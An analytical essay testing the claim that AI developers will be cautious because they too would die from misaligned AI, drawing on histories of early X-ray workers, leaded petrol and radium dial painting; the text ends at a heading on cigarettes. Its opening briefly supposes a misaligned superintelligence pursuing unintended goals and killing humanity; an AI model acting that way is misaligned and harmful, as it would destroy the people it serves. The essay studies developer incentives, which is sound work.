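# Whether developers who share a catastrophic risk show more restraint: the historical evidence

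## The claim that AI developers will be careful because they would die too

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models of their time. Some of them hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many researchers fear that such a system could turn out misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and that it could then kill every human being. Critics often compare these companies with the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes, who went on selling harmful products for decades. A common reply is that AI developers have more reason to be careful, because they would die too if their system caused human extinction, whereas a petrol company could prosper while poisoning the public.

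History can partly answer whether people are more careful when they share the risk. Radiologists, test pilots, laboratory workers and weapons scientists handled things that could kill them, and many left records of what they knew about the danger and what they did about it.

### The argument and the people who make it

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI developers want to go on living.
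2. Misaligned AI could kill everyone, its developers included.
3. So a developer who made a fatal error would bear the cost of it, whereas the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes supposedly left the cost to others.
4. People take more care over a danger when they bear the cost themselves.
5. So AI developers will hold back where those firms did not.

People who make the argument seldom state the fourth step, but the conclusion depends on it, and it is the step that historical cases can test. The third step includes the word "supposedly" because Thomas Midgley, the engineer who introduced lead into petrol, gave himself lead poisoning.

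The best statement of this claim by a named researcher is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019. Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. He has since become head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, so he is now one of the people the argument is about. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) He estimated about a 90% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without further effort from specialists in preventing this. According to the interviewers' summary, he based this partly on the view that the institutions building AI would probably be careful, since extinction would be "just as bad for them as for everyone else".

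The interviewers asked whether competition might make developers continue despite safety failures. Shah thought the usual analogy with nuclear deterrence was misleading, because a nuclear power threatens to hurt the other side, whereas with AI, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too". Firing a missile kills the people who fired it only if the other side retaliates, but releasing a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who released it even if no rival responded. Shah admitted that he would be "a bit worried" if the United States and China thought that whoever built AGI first would win everything. Even then, he expected them to take much less risk than the prize might suggest, because extinction is worse than losing.

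Shah's optimism rested only partly on self-interest. He gave more weight to his expectation that AI would improve gradually, so that systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in a fatal one, and researchers would learn from the failures. Had he expected AI to leap from below human level to far above it within a week, he would have put the chance of disaster at perhaps 70% or more, though he had little confidence in that figure. On this view, developers who want to live still need warnings to act on. Shah still expected such warnings in a later interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, where he predicted that developers would see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. But he added that at some point AI becomes strong enough to take over, and safety methods tested on weaker systems have to keep working on the stronger ones.

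Other writers support individual steps of the argument. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, grants that people who dismiss the danger stand to gain money and power by doing so, but replies that "they have far more interest in remaining alive". He is defending their sincerity and does not infer that they will be careful. He thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) is very dangerous. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supports the second step. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, he described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", which includes him.

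Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He told TIME that switching on an untested superintelligence would be like building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and sending it across the ocean with a thousand people aboard and no test flight. People won't do it, he argued, because it would be stupid. LeCun is relying on ordinary engineering sense more than on fear of death, and he also thinks the danger is far-fetched. His doubt exposes a weakness in the self-preservation argument, because developers who don't believe in the danger have no reason to fear it and so may be the least restrained.

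### Exposure, restraint and moral hazard

Here, exposure means the chance that a person is killed, injured or ruined by something they make, run or approve. Exposure is personal when it falls on particular people while others stay safe, as when a prototype aircraft endangers its pilot but not the company's accountant. It is shared when it falls on everyone at once, including the decision-maker, as human extinction would.

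Personal exposure and the risk of extinction probably affect developers differently. A developer who is personally exposed to a hazard can often protect only himself, with a lead screen or a parachute, and leave the product just as dangerous to customers. Nobody can protect only himself from extinction, which favours the self-preservation argument. But when a hazard harms one person at a time, others can learn from it, as when one worker falls ill and the next puts on gloves. If a complete failure would kill everybody, people can learn only from near misses and smaller accidents. This is why Shah's case depends so heavily on gradual progress.

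"Being careful" is also too vague to look for in a historical record. Restraint can mean abandoning a project, delaying it, studying it first, or adding protection and carrying on, and these differ greatly in how much the developer gives up. A laboratory that buys better ventilation has shown restraint, and so has one that closes. People who expect AI developers to hold back sometimes mean the kinds that require little sacrifice, while people who doubt it usually mean the kinds that require a lot, so the same case can seem to support both views.

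Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because others bear the loss. In the textbook example, a driver whose insurer pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully. A firm whose poison reaches only its customers is in a similar position. The self-preservation argument is in effect that extinction involves no moral hazard, because nobody can pass their own death on to someone else.

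Katja Grace gave the main reply in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Most of the cost of extinction falls on other people, even though the person who risks it dies as well. Anyone who gambles with humanity for private gain will therefore take more risk than is good for society as a whole. A little algebra shows how far exposure helps. Suppose that going ahead with a project brings a person a gain B. Let L be what a catastrophe would cost that person, counting everything he or she cares about. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the person goes ahead, and q the chance if the person stops. On a plain expected-value reckoning, going ahead pays whenever

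B > (p − q) × L

If someone sells a poison that reaches only strangers, and does not care about strangers, L is close to zero and almost any gain is enough for them to go ahead. Being exposed to the danger raises L, but the inequality still leaves out the losses of some eight billion other people, except to the extent that the exposed person cares about them.

One of Grace's examples can be put in these terms. Someone must choose between deploying the largest model yet built and cancelling the project, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. The person values the future of humanity highly, but less than ten times as much as their career. The expected loss from deploying is then less than a tenth of the career's value. The person would lose more than that by cancelling, so they deploy. If cancelling would end their career, they would deploy at any risk up to 10%.

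Someone who shares Shah's view could answer that few people would value their own lives and their children's lives at only ten careers, and that a larger L lowers the stopping point. That is fair, but shared exposure would still only reduce moral hazard, not remove it. For any finite L, some risk is small enough that a developer would run it for private gain, and at that level everyone's combined losses may still be far too large.

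### When exposure should deter

The fourth step of the argument is plausible only under certain conditions, and they come in degrees.

People have to know about a danger before sharing the risk can make them careful. Someone who has never heard that a substance is harmful will handle it freely, no matter who would be harmed. Ignorance and moral hazard can lead to the same accident, but ignorance calls for research and testing, while moral hazard calls for liability or regulation. Sharing the risk can reduce moral hazard, but it helps with ignorance only by giving people a motive to find out about the danger.

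Developers who say AI could kill them may not actually expect it to. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), distinguishes between what people say in public, what they tell themselves in private, and what they actually expect to happen to them. Its explanation of why developers press on includes the normalization of risk, in which a group comes to treat a danger as ordinary because it has lived with it. Public warnings are also a poor guide to belief because a company may have other reasons to issue them. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research instead of directly attacking the evidence against smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts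 this with AI companies, which advertise the future dangers of their products, and he regards the advertising as a strategy too.

A shared risk also deters less when its latency, the time between exposure to the hazard and visible harm, is long. Even someone who is fully informed is less deterred, because the rewards arrive first. Grace thought in 2022 that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it. Some developers now expect a much shorter delay. Newport reports in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that several Anthropic employees said openly that the kinds of AI they are building could kill billions of people within the next few years, though he doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence. If those employees mean what they said, latency does little to excuse a lack of restraint on their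 part.

In the argument, "the developer" is one person who foresees the danger, fears it and stops the work. In a company of thousands, different people may fill these roles. An engineer can resign, but the project will usually go on. An executive can delay a release, subject to a board and investors. If the people who feel the danger most vividly are not the ones who decide, everyone at the company can be at great risk without that having much effect on what the company does.

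Finally, stopping must make the person safer. In the inequality, this is the difference between p and q, and when the two are nearly equal, even an enormous L has little effect. Grace imagines a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000, and who believes that the spread of such AI systems is slowly taking control away from humanity. The client cares about this, but one choice of lawyer hardly changes it, so the client hires the AI and saves $9,900. A developer may likewise believe that a rival would build the dangerous system anyway, or may hope that AI will cure the diseases that would otherwise kill him, and in either case the wish to survive no longer gives him a reason to stop.

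### How to read the historical cases

A case bears on the argument only if we know who was exposed, whether that person also made the decision, what they knew at the time, and whether they then gave up the work, delayed it, studied the hazard, added protection, or carried on. The case of a researcher who died of a hazard that nobody had yet recognized is not evidence that people ignore threats to their own lives, and neither is that of a worker who understood the hazard but had no say in the decision.

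People who clearly show restraint may fear for themselves, but they may also be responding to the law, their reputation, the expense, or concern for others. Timing can help separate these motives. If a laboratory ignored an illness among its customers for years, then bought shields just after one of its own staff developed it, fear for oneself is the likelier explanation. Outside pressure is likelier if the laboratory took precautions only when an insurer or inspector demanded them.

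Selection bias is a harder problem. Histories record people killed by their own work but rarely mention those who quietly dropped a dangerous idea. *Making Sense of the Death Race* shows this bias when it uses historical examples to answer the objection "If everyone dies, they die too". It lists Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed by an exploding engine in 1930; Isaac Newton, whom it describes as poisoned by mercury from his alchemy; the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose findings others used to defend cigarettes; and Midgley. All four are included because they were harmed or may have been. The only person in the passage who shows restraint is Valier's unnamed apprentice, who later developed better safety precautions.

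Fisher's case is a weak example because smoking probably did not cause the colon cancer that killed him. According to the supplement, colon cancer is 39% more common among long-term smokers. At that rate, smoking would account for only about 28% of colon cancers in that group (0.39 / 1.39).

The list shows that exposure to a danger does not always deter people, even clever ones. It cannot show how often exposure deters them, because it leaves out the inventors who gave up. Suppose a thousand inventors each have an idea for a deadly machine. Nine hundred abandon it out of fear, a hundred build it, and ten of those die. The list would contain the same ten names if there had been only a hundred inventors, all of whom built the machine, even though fear would then have stopped nobody.

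For each technology that went badly wrong, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, Nielsen counts thousands whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. This is a useful corrective to lists of disasters, which leave out such successes. But Nielsen credits institutions, and most of those technologies were never likely to kill their inventors, so they provide little evidence about self-preservation. The record of risks shared by everyone has the opposite bias. Nobody would be left to record a gamble that killed everyone, so every case on record is one that humanity survived, whether through care or luck.

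Comparing people who did the same work with the same knowledge, only some of whom stood to be hurt, would avoid much of this problem. Any difference in their behaviour would then be hard to attribute to temperament or to the period they lived in. Few of the historical cases allow this comparison. Shah told AI Impacts that case studies of how people had dealt with new technologies were among the things that could change his mind.

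## Early radiologists and radium researchers

Wilhelm Röntgen, a German physicist, discovered X-rays in November 1895. Within weeks of his announcement, doctors, physicists, electricians and showmen were experimenting with them, and sales of the equipment were unrestricted. Operators stood beside the tube for every patient, and many tested it by holding a hand in the beam, so their own dose built up. Most could have chosen to stop exposing themselves, unlike the women whom factories later employed to paint watch dials with radium. Their behavior is therefore a fairly direct test of the self-preservation argument, at least for personal exposure.

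### Burns that nobody could explain

The first injuries came within months. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) describes an experimenter who gave himself a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head. Another, who exposed his abdomen for two hours a day, developed pain and diarrhoea. His symptoms cleared up during a fortnight in the country, returned when he resumed his experiments, and disappeared once he shielded himself with lead. He could work out how to protect himself because the harm came and went so quickly.

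News of such injuries spread fast. In August 1896 the *Electrical Review* described Herbert Hawks, a student who had demonstrated an X-ray machine in a New York department store for two to three hours at a time over four days. He lost the skin on his hands and the hair on his face. By the end of that year, X-ray burns were front-page news in most of the leading electrical, medical and scientific periodicals, according to Herzig's *In the Name of Science* (2001). Elihu Thomson, an American physicist, deliberately held a finger in the beam over several days and damaged it badly. He then urged others to avoid overexposure, or "there may be cause for regret when too late" (quoted in Lambert, *Radiation*, 2001). The New York Press reported his experiment under the headline "Danger Lies in the X Rays".

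People agreed that something near the X-ray tube caused burns, but disagreed about what. Some suspected ozone or particles of platinum. Many, including Silvanus Thompson, the first president of Britain's Röntgen Society, blamed electric charges. This mattered because an operator who blamed electricity might put up a grounded metal screen and go on standing in the beam.

In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* (1898), Stover told fellow doctors in Denver that X-rays from proper equipment, properly used, would burn nobody. He thought most burns came from the wrong kind of current. To show that he meant it, he said he had stood about thirty times for a quarter of an hour with his chest a couple of inches from the tube, so that others could watch his heart. Risking his own body did not make him careful, because he did not believe there was a risk. He did recommend shorter exposures and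 more distance from the tube, which would have reduced the dose regardless of what caused the burns.

William Rollins, a Boston dentist who became the best-known early advocate of protection, at first made the same mistake. In a letter of May 1898, *Burning by Röntgen Rays*, he insisted that X-rays could not burn. He had produced severe burns with a tube that gave off no X-rays, and he repeated the inventor Nikola Tesla's advice that a grounded aluminium screen would prevent such burns. In 1901 he tested that advice on four guinea pigs. He exposed two of them to X-rays through two aluminium screens, one of them grounded, and handled the other two the same way without X-rays. A review of his *Notes on X-Light* (1905) reports that rays that had passed through both screens could still burn and kill. Robert Kienböck had reached the same conclusion from experiments on rats in 1900, and Doll dates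 its general acceptance to these two sets of results. Yet the Boston journal that published Rollins's 1901 article also published E. A. Codman's "No practical danger from the x-ray" that year, according to a timeline by the American Academy of Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology (AAOMR).

Rollins's friend Francis Williams, a physician, protected himself without waiting for proof of harm. He reasoned that rays able to penetrate matter so well must have some effect on the body.

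### Those who stopped and those who carried on

Clarence Dally, a glassblower in Thomas Edison's New Jersey laboratory, worked on X-ray tubes from 1896. By 1900 he had lost his eyebrows and eyelashes, and he kept switching hands to keep working despite the pain. Surgeons amputated his left hand after a skin graft failed in 1902, and eventually amputated both arms. He died of cancer in October 1904, the first American known to have died after prolonged exposure to X-rays.

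Edison had given up X-rays by then. In August 1903 he told a newspaper that he had stopped two years earlier, when he nearly lost his eyesight and Dally practically lost the use of his arms. The Martinos Center, an imaging research centre in Boston, quotes the interview, in which Edison added, "I am afraid of radium and polonium too". He abandoned the work altogether, which is the strongest form of restraint, and gave harm to himself as one of the reasons. But he stopped about five years after he first complained of sore eyes, in 1896. He also had a commercial reason. AuntMinnieEurope's *Was Clarence Dally a radiology martyr or victim* quotes a later account in which Edison recalled dropping his planned X-ray lamp because it had injured Dally and because it "would not be a very popular kind of light".

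Dally had less choice than Edison, who could turn to other inventions. After the amputations, Dally's surgeon said Dally would have to live on Edison's generosity or starve, according to Today in Science History.

When Edison spoke out, medical journals mocked him for repeating what doctors had learned seven years before. Yet some of the doctors who knew most about the danger kept working with X-rays. Mihran Kassabian of Philadelphia published a report on X-rays as an irritant, then took a post in a hospital X-ray laboratory in 1903 while his hands were getting worse. He worked through several operations until he was too weak to continue, and died of cancer in 1910. Charles Leonard, also of Philadelphia, published warnings to other specialists and continued his research as surgeons removed a finger, then his hand and forearm, then the rest of the arm. Walter Dodd of Boston had about fifty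 operations. He put off having a little finger amputated for months because he needed it to grip the controls of his machine.

Herzig does not try to explain why individuals chose this, but she shows that the profession honoured them for it, so an injury could raise a doctor's standing. Kassabian's obituary, *Dr. Mihran K. Kassabian* (1910), called his life "a sacrifice on the altar of science". Percy Brown, a president of the American Roentgen Ray Society who had radiation injuries himself, wrote that people had ample warning within ninety days of Röntgen's announcement. He defined the field's true founders as those who stayed anyway.

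Brown also listed the people who left the field: showmen, physicists who had moved on to other problems, and doctors who thought X-rays should be left to specialists. Some of them may have left out of fear, but nobody collected their biographies.

### Cancers that came decades later

Doll objects to calling these people martyrs and thinks "victims" would be better, since they did not know beforehand what might happen to them. Herzig responds to that kind of account that most investigators were neither so passive nor so unwitting. Both are partly right, because investigators had much more warning of burns than of cancer, the two main injuries. Burns appeared within days or weeks, and everyone in the field knew about them. Doctors did not report the first skin cancer from X-rays until 1902, and for a long time they could not know how late such cancers could appear.

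Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015) measured these delays in *Early X-ray workers*. They studied 412 people whom the profession counted as victims of radiation work, most of them listed in a German book of honour, and traced the illness of nearly 200 who died of skin cancer caused by X-rays. They compared their results with those of Hesse, a German doctor who had made the same calculation in 1911.

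| Years from first using X-rays to | Hesse, 1911 | Kemerink and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic skin inflammation | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Skin cancer (or, in the later study, loss of a finger) | 9 | 19.5 |
| Death | 9.5 | 30.4 |

Hesse could look back on only 15 years of X-ray use, so he saw only the cancers that developed fastest. The slowest in his sample had taken 14 years. Because these cancers took more than 16 years to appear on average, an operator who read Hesse's results after 16 healthy years could reasonably, but wrongly, have thought the danger was over.

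Several operators believed they were immune to X-rays because they had worked for years without serious injury. The damage often dated from early in their careers, when doses were highest, and by the time it showed, giving up X-ray work did little good. This makes it less strange that Kassabian and Leonard kept working, because fear of death no longer gave them much reason to stop.

Radium followed a similar course. Marie and Pierre Curie announced its discovery in 1898. Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, the discoverer of radioactivity, both burned their skin by carrying radioactive samples in their pockets. Doctors soon saw that the tissue damage that showed radium was dangerous might also make it valuable for destroying tumours. Pierre Curie died in a street accident in 1906, so nobody can know what radium would eventually have done to him. Marie Curie died in 1934, 36 years after the discovery.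 Doll gives the cause as chronic myeloid leukaemia, while Lambert says it was probably aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. Specialists at the time were still undecided whether radiation caused leukaemia.

### Twenty-five years to the first British rules

German radiologists were the first to act. Heinrich Albers-Schönberg of Hamburg wrote rules for self-protection in 1903 and warned against testing a tube with one's own hand. That year he also found that X-rays damaged the testes of rabbits. By 1905, a visitor described him as wearing a suit of armour from his moustache to his feet. The German Radiological Society published protection rules in 1913.

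In Britain the Röntgen Society recommended a code of practice in 1915, when the war was bringing in many new operators, but few people seem to have taken notice. In March 1921 the pioneering radiologist Ironside Bruce died of aplastic anaemia. Newspapers asked whether hospitals shielded their X-ray tubes properly, and the Röntgen Society responded by disparaging the scientific competence of the press. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Ironside Bruce and the sacrifices made by the early x-ray martyrs* recounts that radiologists formed the British X-ray and Radium Protection Committee in the shock that followed his death. The committee published its recommendations that year. The American Roentgen Ray Society had set up its own committee in 1920, and in 1928 an international congress in Stockholm adopted the British rules with small changes.

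About 25 years passed between the first burns and the British rules. Uncertainty about their cause explains roughly the first five years of delay. After Dally's death in 1904, specialists had clear evidence that X-rays could kill the operator, and by 1911 doctors had reported more than fifty cases of cancer. Ignorance of the basic danger cannot explain the roughly 17 years between Dally's death and the rules.

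Part of this delay was technical. Radiologists had no agreed unit of exposure until 1928, so a committee could hardly set a numerical limit. But Rollins had already offered a workable test, in which shielding was adequate if a photographic plate outside the shielded tube had not fogged after seven minutes. He published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging colleagues to keep exposure as low as possible, and they often ignored him. The profession lacked a way to make newcomers use what its experienced members knew. Eller (1920), in *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, describes buying a dental X-ray machine and being assured "over and over again" that he needed no lead screen beyond the glass bowl around the tube. In May 1918 the fingers of his right hand broke out in a rash, and at first he had no idea why.

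Rules are only one measure of care, and individual operators had reduced the danger long before 1921. Kemerink and colleagues estimated the chance that a new X-ray worker would eventually die from radiation. For those who started in 1896, the risk was about 13% in Germany and 24% in the United States, though they call these figures somewhat speculative. The risk fell to about 2% for Americans who started in 1900–1903 and 1.3% for Germans who started in 1905–1908. Most of the fall came before any national society had published rules. Kemerink and colleagues attribute it to both better equipment and changed behaviour, but don't separate the two effects.

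### Death rates before and after the rules

Smith and Doll reported in 1981 that British radiologists who entered the profession before 1921 died of cancer at a rate 75% above that of other doctors. The radiologists' death rate from other causes was lower, so general ill health does not explain the excess.

Berrington and colleagues (2001), in *100 years of observation on British radiologists*, tracked deaths until the start of 1997 among people who had joined a radiological society between 1897 and 1979. Among those who joined after 1920, cancer deaths were 1.04 times the number expected from the death rates of all doctors (standardized mortality ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.21), so there was no clear excess.

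However, the risk rose with time since joining, and among radiologists who had joined more than forty years earlier the ratio was 1.41 (interval 1.03 to 1.90). Berrington and colleagues attribute this late excess to people who joined between 1921 and 1954. They found none among those who joined after 1954, whose doses were probably lower. A radiologist who started in 1925 could therefore follow the 1921 rules, never suffer a burn, and still be at higher risk of dying of cancer in the late 1960s.

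The rules left this gap because they were designed around visible harm. The 1928 recommendations, which the American government printed as *X-Ray and Radium Protection*, listed the known effects to guard against: injuries to surface tissues, and disturbances of the internal organs and the blood. Cancer was not on the list, although doctors had known about X-ray skin cancers for a quarter of a century. Most experts believed that an operator who avoided visible tissue damage would avoid cancer too. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a monthly limit of one hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin, which is very roughly 700 millisieverts a year, or 35 times the present limit for workers.

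The first strong statistical evidence on leukaemia came in 1944, when March compared the death notices of American radiologists with those of other doctors. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of deaths among the radiologists (about eight of 173) and 0.44% among the other doctors. No single operator could have noticed this difference from personal experience.

A larger American study in *Radiology* compared 43,763 radiologists with 64,990 psychiatrists, all of whom graduated from medical school between 1916 and 2006. The researchers chose psychiatrists because they were unlikely to have worked with radiation. According to ecancer, radiologists who graduated before 1940 had higher death rates from several conditions, including melanoma, stroke and cancers of the blood and bone marrow. Male radiologists who graduated after 1940 had a lower overall death rate than the psychiatrists and a similar risk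 of dying from cancer. The researchers think that better protection and safer equipment probably explain the improvement. However, only 12% of the male radiologists had died, according to MDedge's *Radiologists no longer have higher risk of cancer-related death*, so the study cannot yet rule out excess deaths later in life among the most recent graduates.

### Whether exposure worked in the end

A defender of the self-preservation argument could read this history as a success. Once radiologists understood the harm, they wrote rules for themselves, four decades before British law required any in 1961. They also protected themselves before their patients. The 1928 text told heads of departments to protect their personnel, whereas Rollins's advice on sparing patients unnecessary radiation was adopted much later. Fear for their own safety would explain this order, but operators also needed protection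 more than patients did because they were exposed every day.

The timing does not fit this reading very well. At least five more American X-ray workers had died by 1908, and neither these deaths nor Dally's led to common rules in the United States or Britain. Injured patients began suing in about 1900, and the press was attacking hospitals when the British committee formed, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as the death of a colleague. Equipment suppliers fit the reading even less well. In Germany, manufacturers, engineers and salesmen were about 2.8 times as likely as doctors to become victims. If exposure reliably made people careful, suppliers should have been the first to promote shielding, yet when Eller bought a machine in about 1917, he was assured that he needed no screen.

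Exposure probably did push radiologists towards one kind of restraint, adding protection while they carried on working. This may well have been the right choice, since the work helped so many patients, and a doctor who started in 1905 might knowingly have accepted a risk of one or two per cent. Few specialists gave up the work, and nobody seems to have proposed delaying the use of X-rays until researchers had studied them. Protection improved only as the number of victims grew. By 1959 the memorial in Hamburg and its supplementary list named 360. Later radiologists learned from these deaths, but slowly. An expert meeting in Canada did not conclude until 1949 that any dose of radiation might carry some risk.

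## Leaded petrol, radium paint and cigarettes: who inside the firms was exposed

Lead, radium and tobacco all injured people inside the firms that sold them, including an inventor and a founder. This complicates the self-preservation argument, which contrasts AI developers with manufacturers who supposedly left the harm to other people. But the danger varied greatly by job, and the people who faced most of it usually had little say in what the firm did.

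### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. It also passes through the skin and damages the brain. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors first tried it in petrol in 1921. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) reports that they had other viable additives but expected lead to make more money. In 1923 Midgley estimated that it would take a fifth of the petrol market, which at three cents a gallon would be worth about $36 million a year (*Ethyl lead gas history*, Environmental History).

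Midgley spent several months in Florida recovering from his own lead poisoning. In October 1924 the additive began killing workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* describes men who became disoriented, then violent, and had to be wrestled into straitjackets. It reports two dozen poisoned and six dead at Bayway, and 11 more deaths at General Motors and DuPont plants around the same time. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2019) gives five deaths at Bayway, all within a week. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* recounts that Standard's spokesman blamed the deaths on chemical "experiments" and would not tell reporters exactly what the substance was.

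At a press conference that month, Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead. "I'm not taking any chance whatever," he said, adding that he wouldn't be even if he did it every day. BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* calls this perhaps a little disingenuous, given his stay in Florida. He may still have half believed it, since falling ill and recovering could have persuaded him that the illness was avoidable and temporary. He also blamed the workers for accidents, saying the liquid became dangerous "due to carelessness of the men in handling it", a remark that the Cry Wolf Project takes from a history of workers' safety. Someone who thinks only careless people get hurt can have first-hand knowledge of a danger and still not fear it.

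The companies had put leaded petrol on sale in February 1923, and Midgley's poisoning did not make them withdraw it. They suspended sales in May 1925, after selling about 300 million gallons. By then several plants had reported deaths, and the Public Health Service was about to hold a conference on leaded petrol. The delay and study were both forms of restraint, but they followed public alarm. A committee of outside experts then examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that it found no good grounds for a ban if the government regulated how the fuel was made and handled, though it warned that longer experience might reveal slower harm. Sales resumed that year.

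Executives could avoid the concentrated liquid, but they and their children breathed exhaust fumes like everyone else, so exposure to leaded petrol was to some extent shared. This did not restrain them, perhaps because the dose was small, the harm was slow, and the committee had found no sign of harm.

### Radium paint at one company

In 1913 Sabin von Sochocky, a physician, developed a luminous paint by mixing a little radium into zinc sulphide. He co-founded the company that became the US Radium Corporation, in Orange, New Jersey. At its peak, the company employed a few hundred young women to paint watch and instrument dials. The chemists who extracted the radium worked on the same site, and a small group of managers ran the business.

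Von Sochocky probably had more contact with radium than anyone else there. By 1921 he had supervised the extraction of about 30 grams of it. He was so contaminated that when he measured radioactivity with an electroscope, he had to subtract the effect of his own body, according to *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2021).

The painters' fine brushes soon lost their shape, and instructors taught them to restore the point with their lips. The company paid them by the piece, and the faster they worked, the more paint they swallowed. Frederick Hoffman, an insurance statistician, calculated that a woman who painted 250 dials a day and licked the brush fourteen times for each would swallow about 1.75 grams of paint. Sharpe, in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters*, puts the weekly dose at 15 to 125 micrograms of radioactive material. Most of this would leave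 the body, but in 1941 experts set the maximum that a worker's body should ever hold at 0.1 micrograms.

*Radium in Humans* (Rowland, 1994) gives average radium intakes for the whole American dial industry. Painters took in more than ten times as much as people who only handled the dials, and about a hundred times as much as white-collar staff who worked away from the dials. A company president could therefore work in the business for years at very little risk from radium.

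Chemists fell somewhere in between. According to *Radium Girls*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, they worked behind lead screens, with tongs and masks. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who joined the company from the US Bureau of Standards in 1920, testified that the bureau also provided shields and forceps, and that everyone there had learned of the dangers. But not every chemist at Orange can have been so careful. Cecil Drinker, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, visited the plant in 1924 and noticed severe lesions on the hands and arms of its chemist, Edwin Leman. According to a passage by the writer Robert Johnson, reproduced in Lewin (2017), *Common industrial lab safety practices 1906-1930?*, Leman denied that the paint had caused them or that he was in any future danger. He died of aplastic anaemia in June 1925, aged 36. The autopsy found radioactivity in his lungs,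 spleen and bones, and the investigators suspected radioactive dust, which a lead screen would have done little to stop.

Leman's attitude was common among people who handled radium, many of whom deliberately took it internally. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the company, swallowed some to see how fast his body would get rid of it. William Bailey, who sold radium water, evidently drank it too, since scientists who exhumed him in 1970 found radium in his body. A midwestern doctor named Findley John injected hundreds of patients or gave them radium by mouth, took about 1,000 micrograms himself and gave his wife about 200. Researchers later traced 29 of his patients and found that five had developed bone cancer. John was still alive at 82. The American Medical Association approved such preparations from 1914 to 1932. These men misjudged the danger and exposed themselves to it along with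 their customers, and their willingness to take the product probably made them more persuasive salesmen.

Historians disagree about how much the company knew. Environmental History's *Radium girls* holds that the painters did not know of a danger that the owners understood. Sharpe thinks that neither the company, nor the workers, nor the doctors knew how dangerous radium was inside the body. Both can be right, because what the company knew changed over time. Scientists had long known that radium burned the skin and damaged the blood. Hardly anyone had studied the effects of repeatedly swallowing small amounts, and many doctors thought it did people good. In January 1923 a chemist for New Jersey's health department wrote that radium had probably caused the jaw disease of a former painter. By June 1924 the managers had been warned directly, when Drinker reported to the company that radium was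 the likely cause of the illnesses.

Arthur Roeder, the company's treasurer, replaced von Sochocky as president in 1921. He rejected Drinker's conclusion, blamed an infection caught outside the factory, and threatened to sue if Drinker published. The company then gave the state labour department a version of the report in which "every girl is in perfect condition". Drinker's colleague Alice Hamilton discovered this in 1925, and Drinker published the original, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013). In 1928 Roeder's successors were still contesting the illness. Five painters were suing, and in April the company's experts tested them for radium by holding an electroscope two or three feet away, with a table partly in between, and found none. In November an independent physicist took part in another test and pronounced all five women radioactive.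 By then the company had settled, paying each of them $10,000 and a pension of $600 a year without admitting liability.

At least one manager was exposed to radium as well as the workers. Howard Barker, a member of the April team, was the company's vice-president and also its chief physicist, so he had worked near radium. In 1925 he had helped to measure the radioactivity in Leman's body. He joined the company's side despite his own exposure and the death of a close colleague.

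Von Sochocky, by contrast, suggested after Leman's death that Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, look at the dial painters, and he helped Martland devise ways of measuring radium in living people. While doing so he discovered that his own breath was more radioactive than the painters'. He kept helping until he died of aplastic anaemia in November 1928, after 13 blood transfusions. Sharing the harm may not have been what changed his mind, because he had lost the presidency in January 1921 and left the company the next year, so by 1925 he no longer had a job there to protect. While he ran the company, his painters were licking their brushes. Time's *Death of Radium Painter* puts his discovery of what was wrong eight years before his death, which would mean that he knew in 1920, while he was still in charge. Coursey and Sharpe both date the diagnosis to 1925, which is more convincing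 because Martland made the diagnosis and recorded it.

Protecting the painters would have been cheap. Many other manufacturers used an oil or varnish paint that workers could apply with glass rods or metal pens, whereas von Sochocky's water-based paint needed a brush. The industry gave up lip-pointing after 1925, and Rowland knew of no radium-induced cancer in anyone who started dial painting after that year. The company later maintained that it had forbidden the practice in 1924, but by its own account this was after a dental firm had reported sick employees. Another large manufacturer, Radium Dial in Illinois, made much the same excuse as Midgley when it told a government investigator in 1925 that it was practically impossible to stop the women from putting brushes in their mouths.

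A 1929 federal report counted 23 deaths in the American radium industry, 15 of them among dial painters. Five of the other eight had worked at the Orange plant. So the danger reached laboratory staff too, but it fell mostly on the painters, who had no say in how the company made its paint.

### Smoking among the people who sold cigarettes

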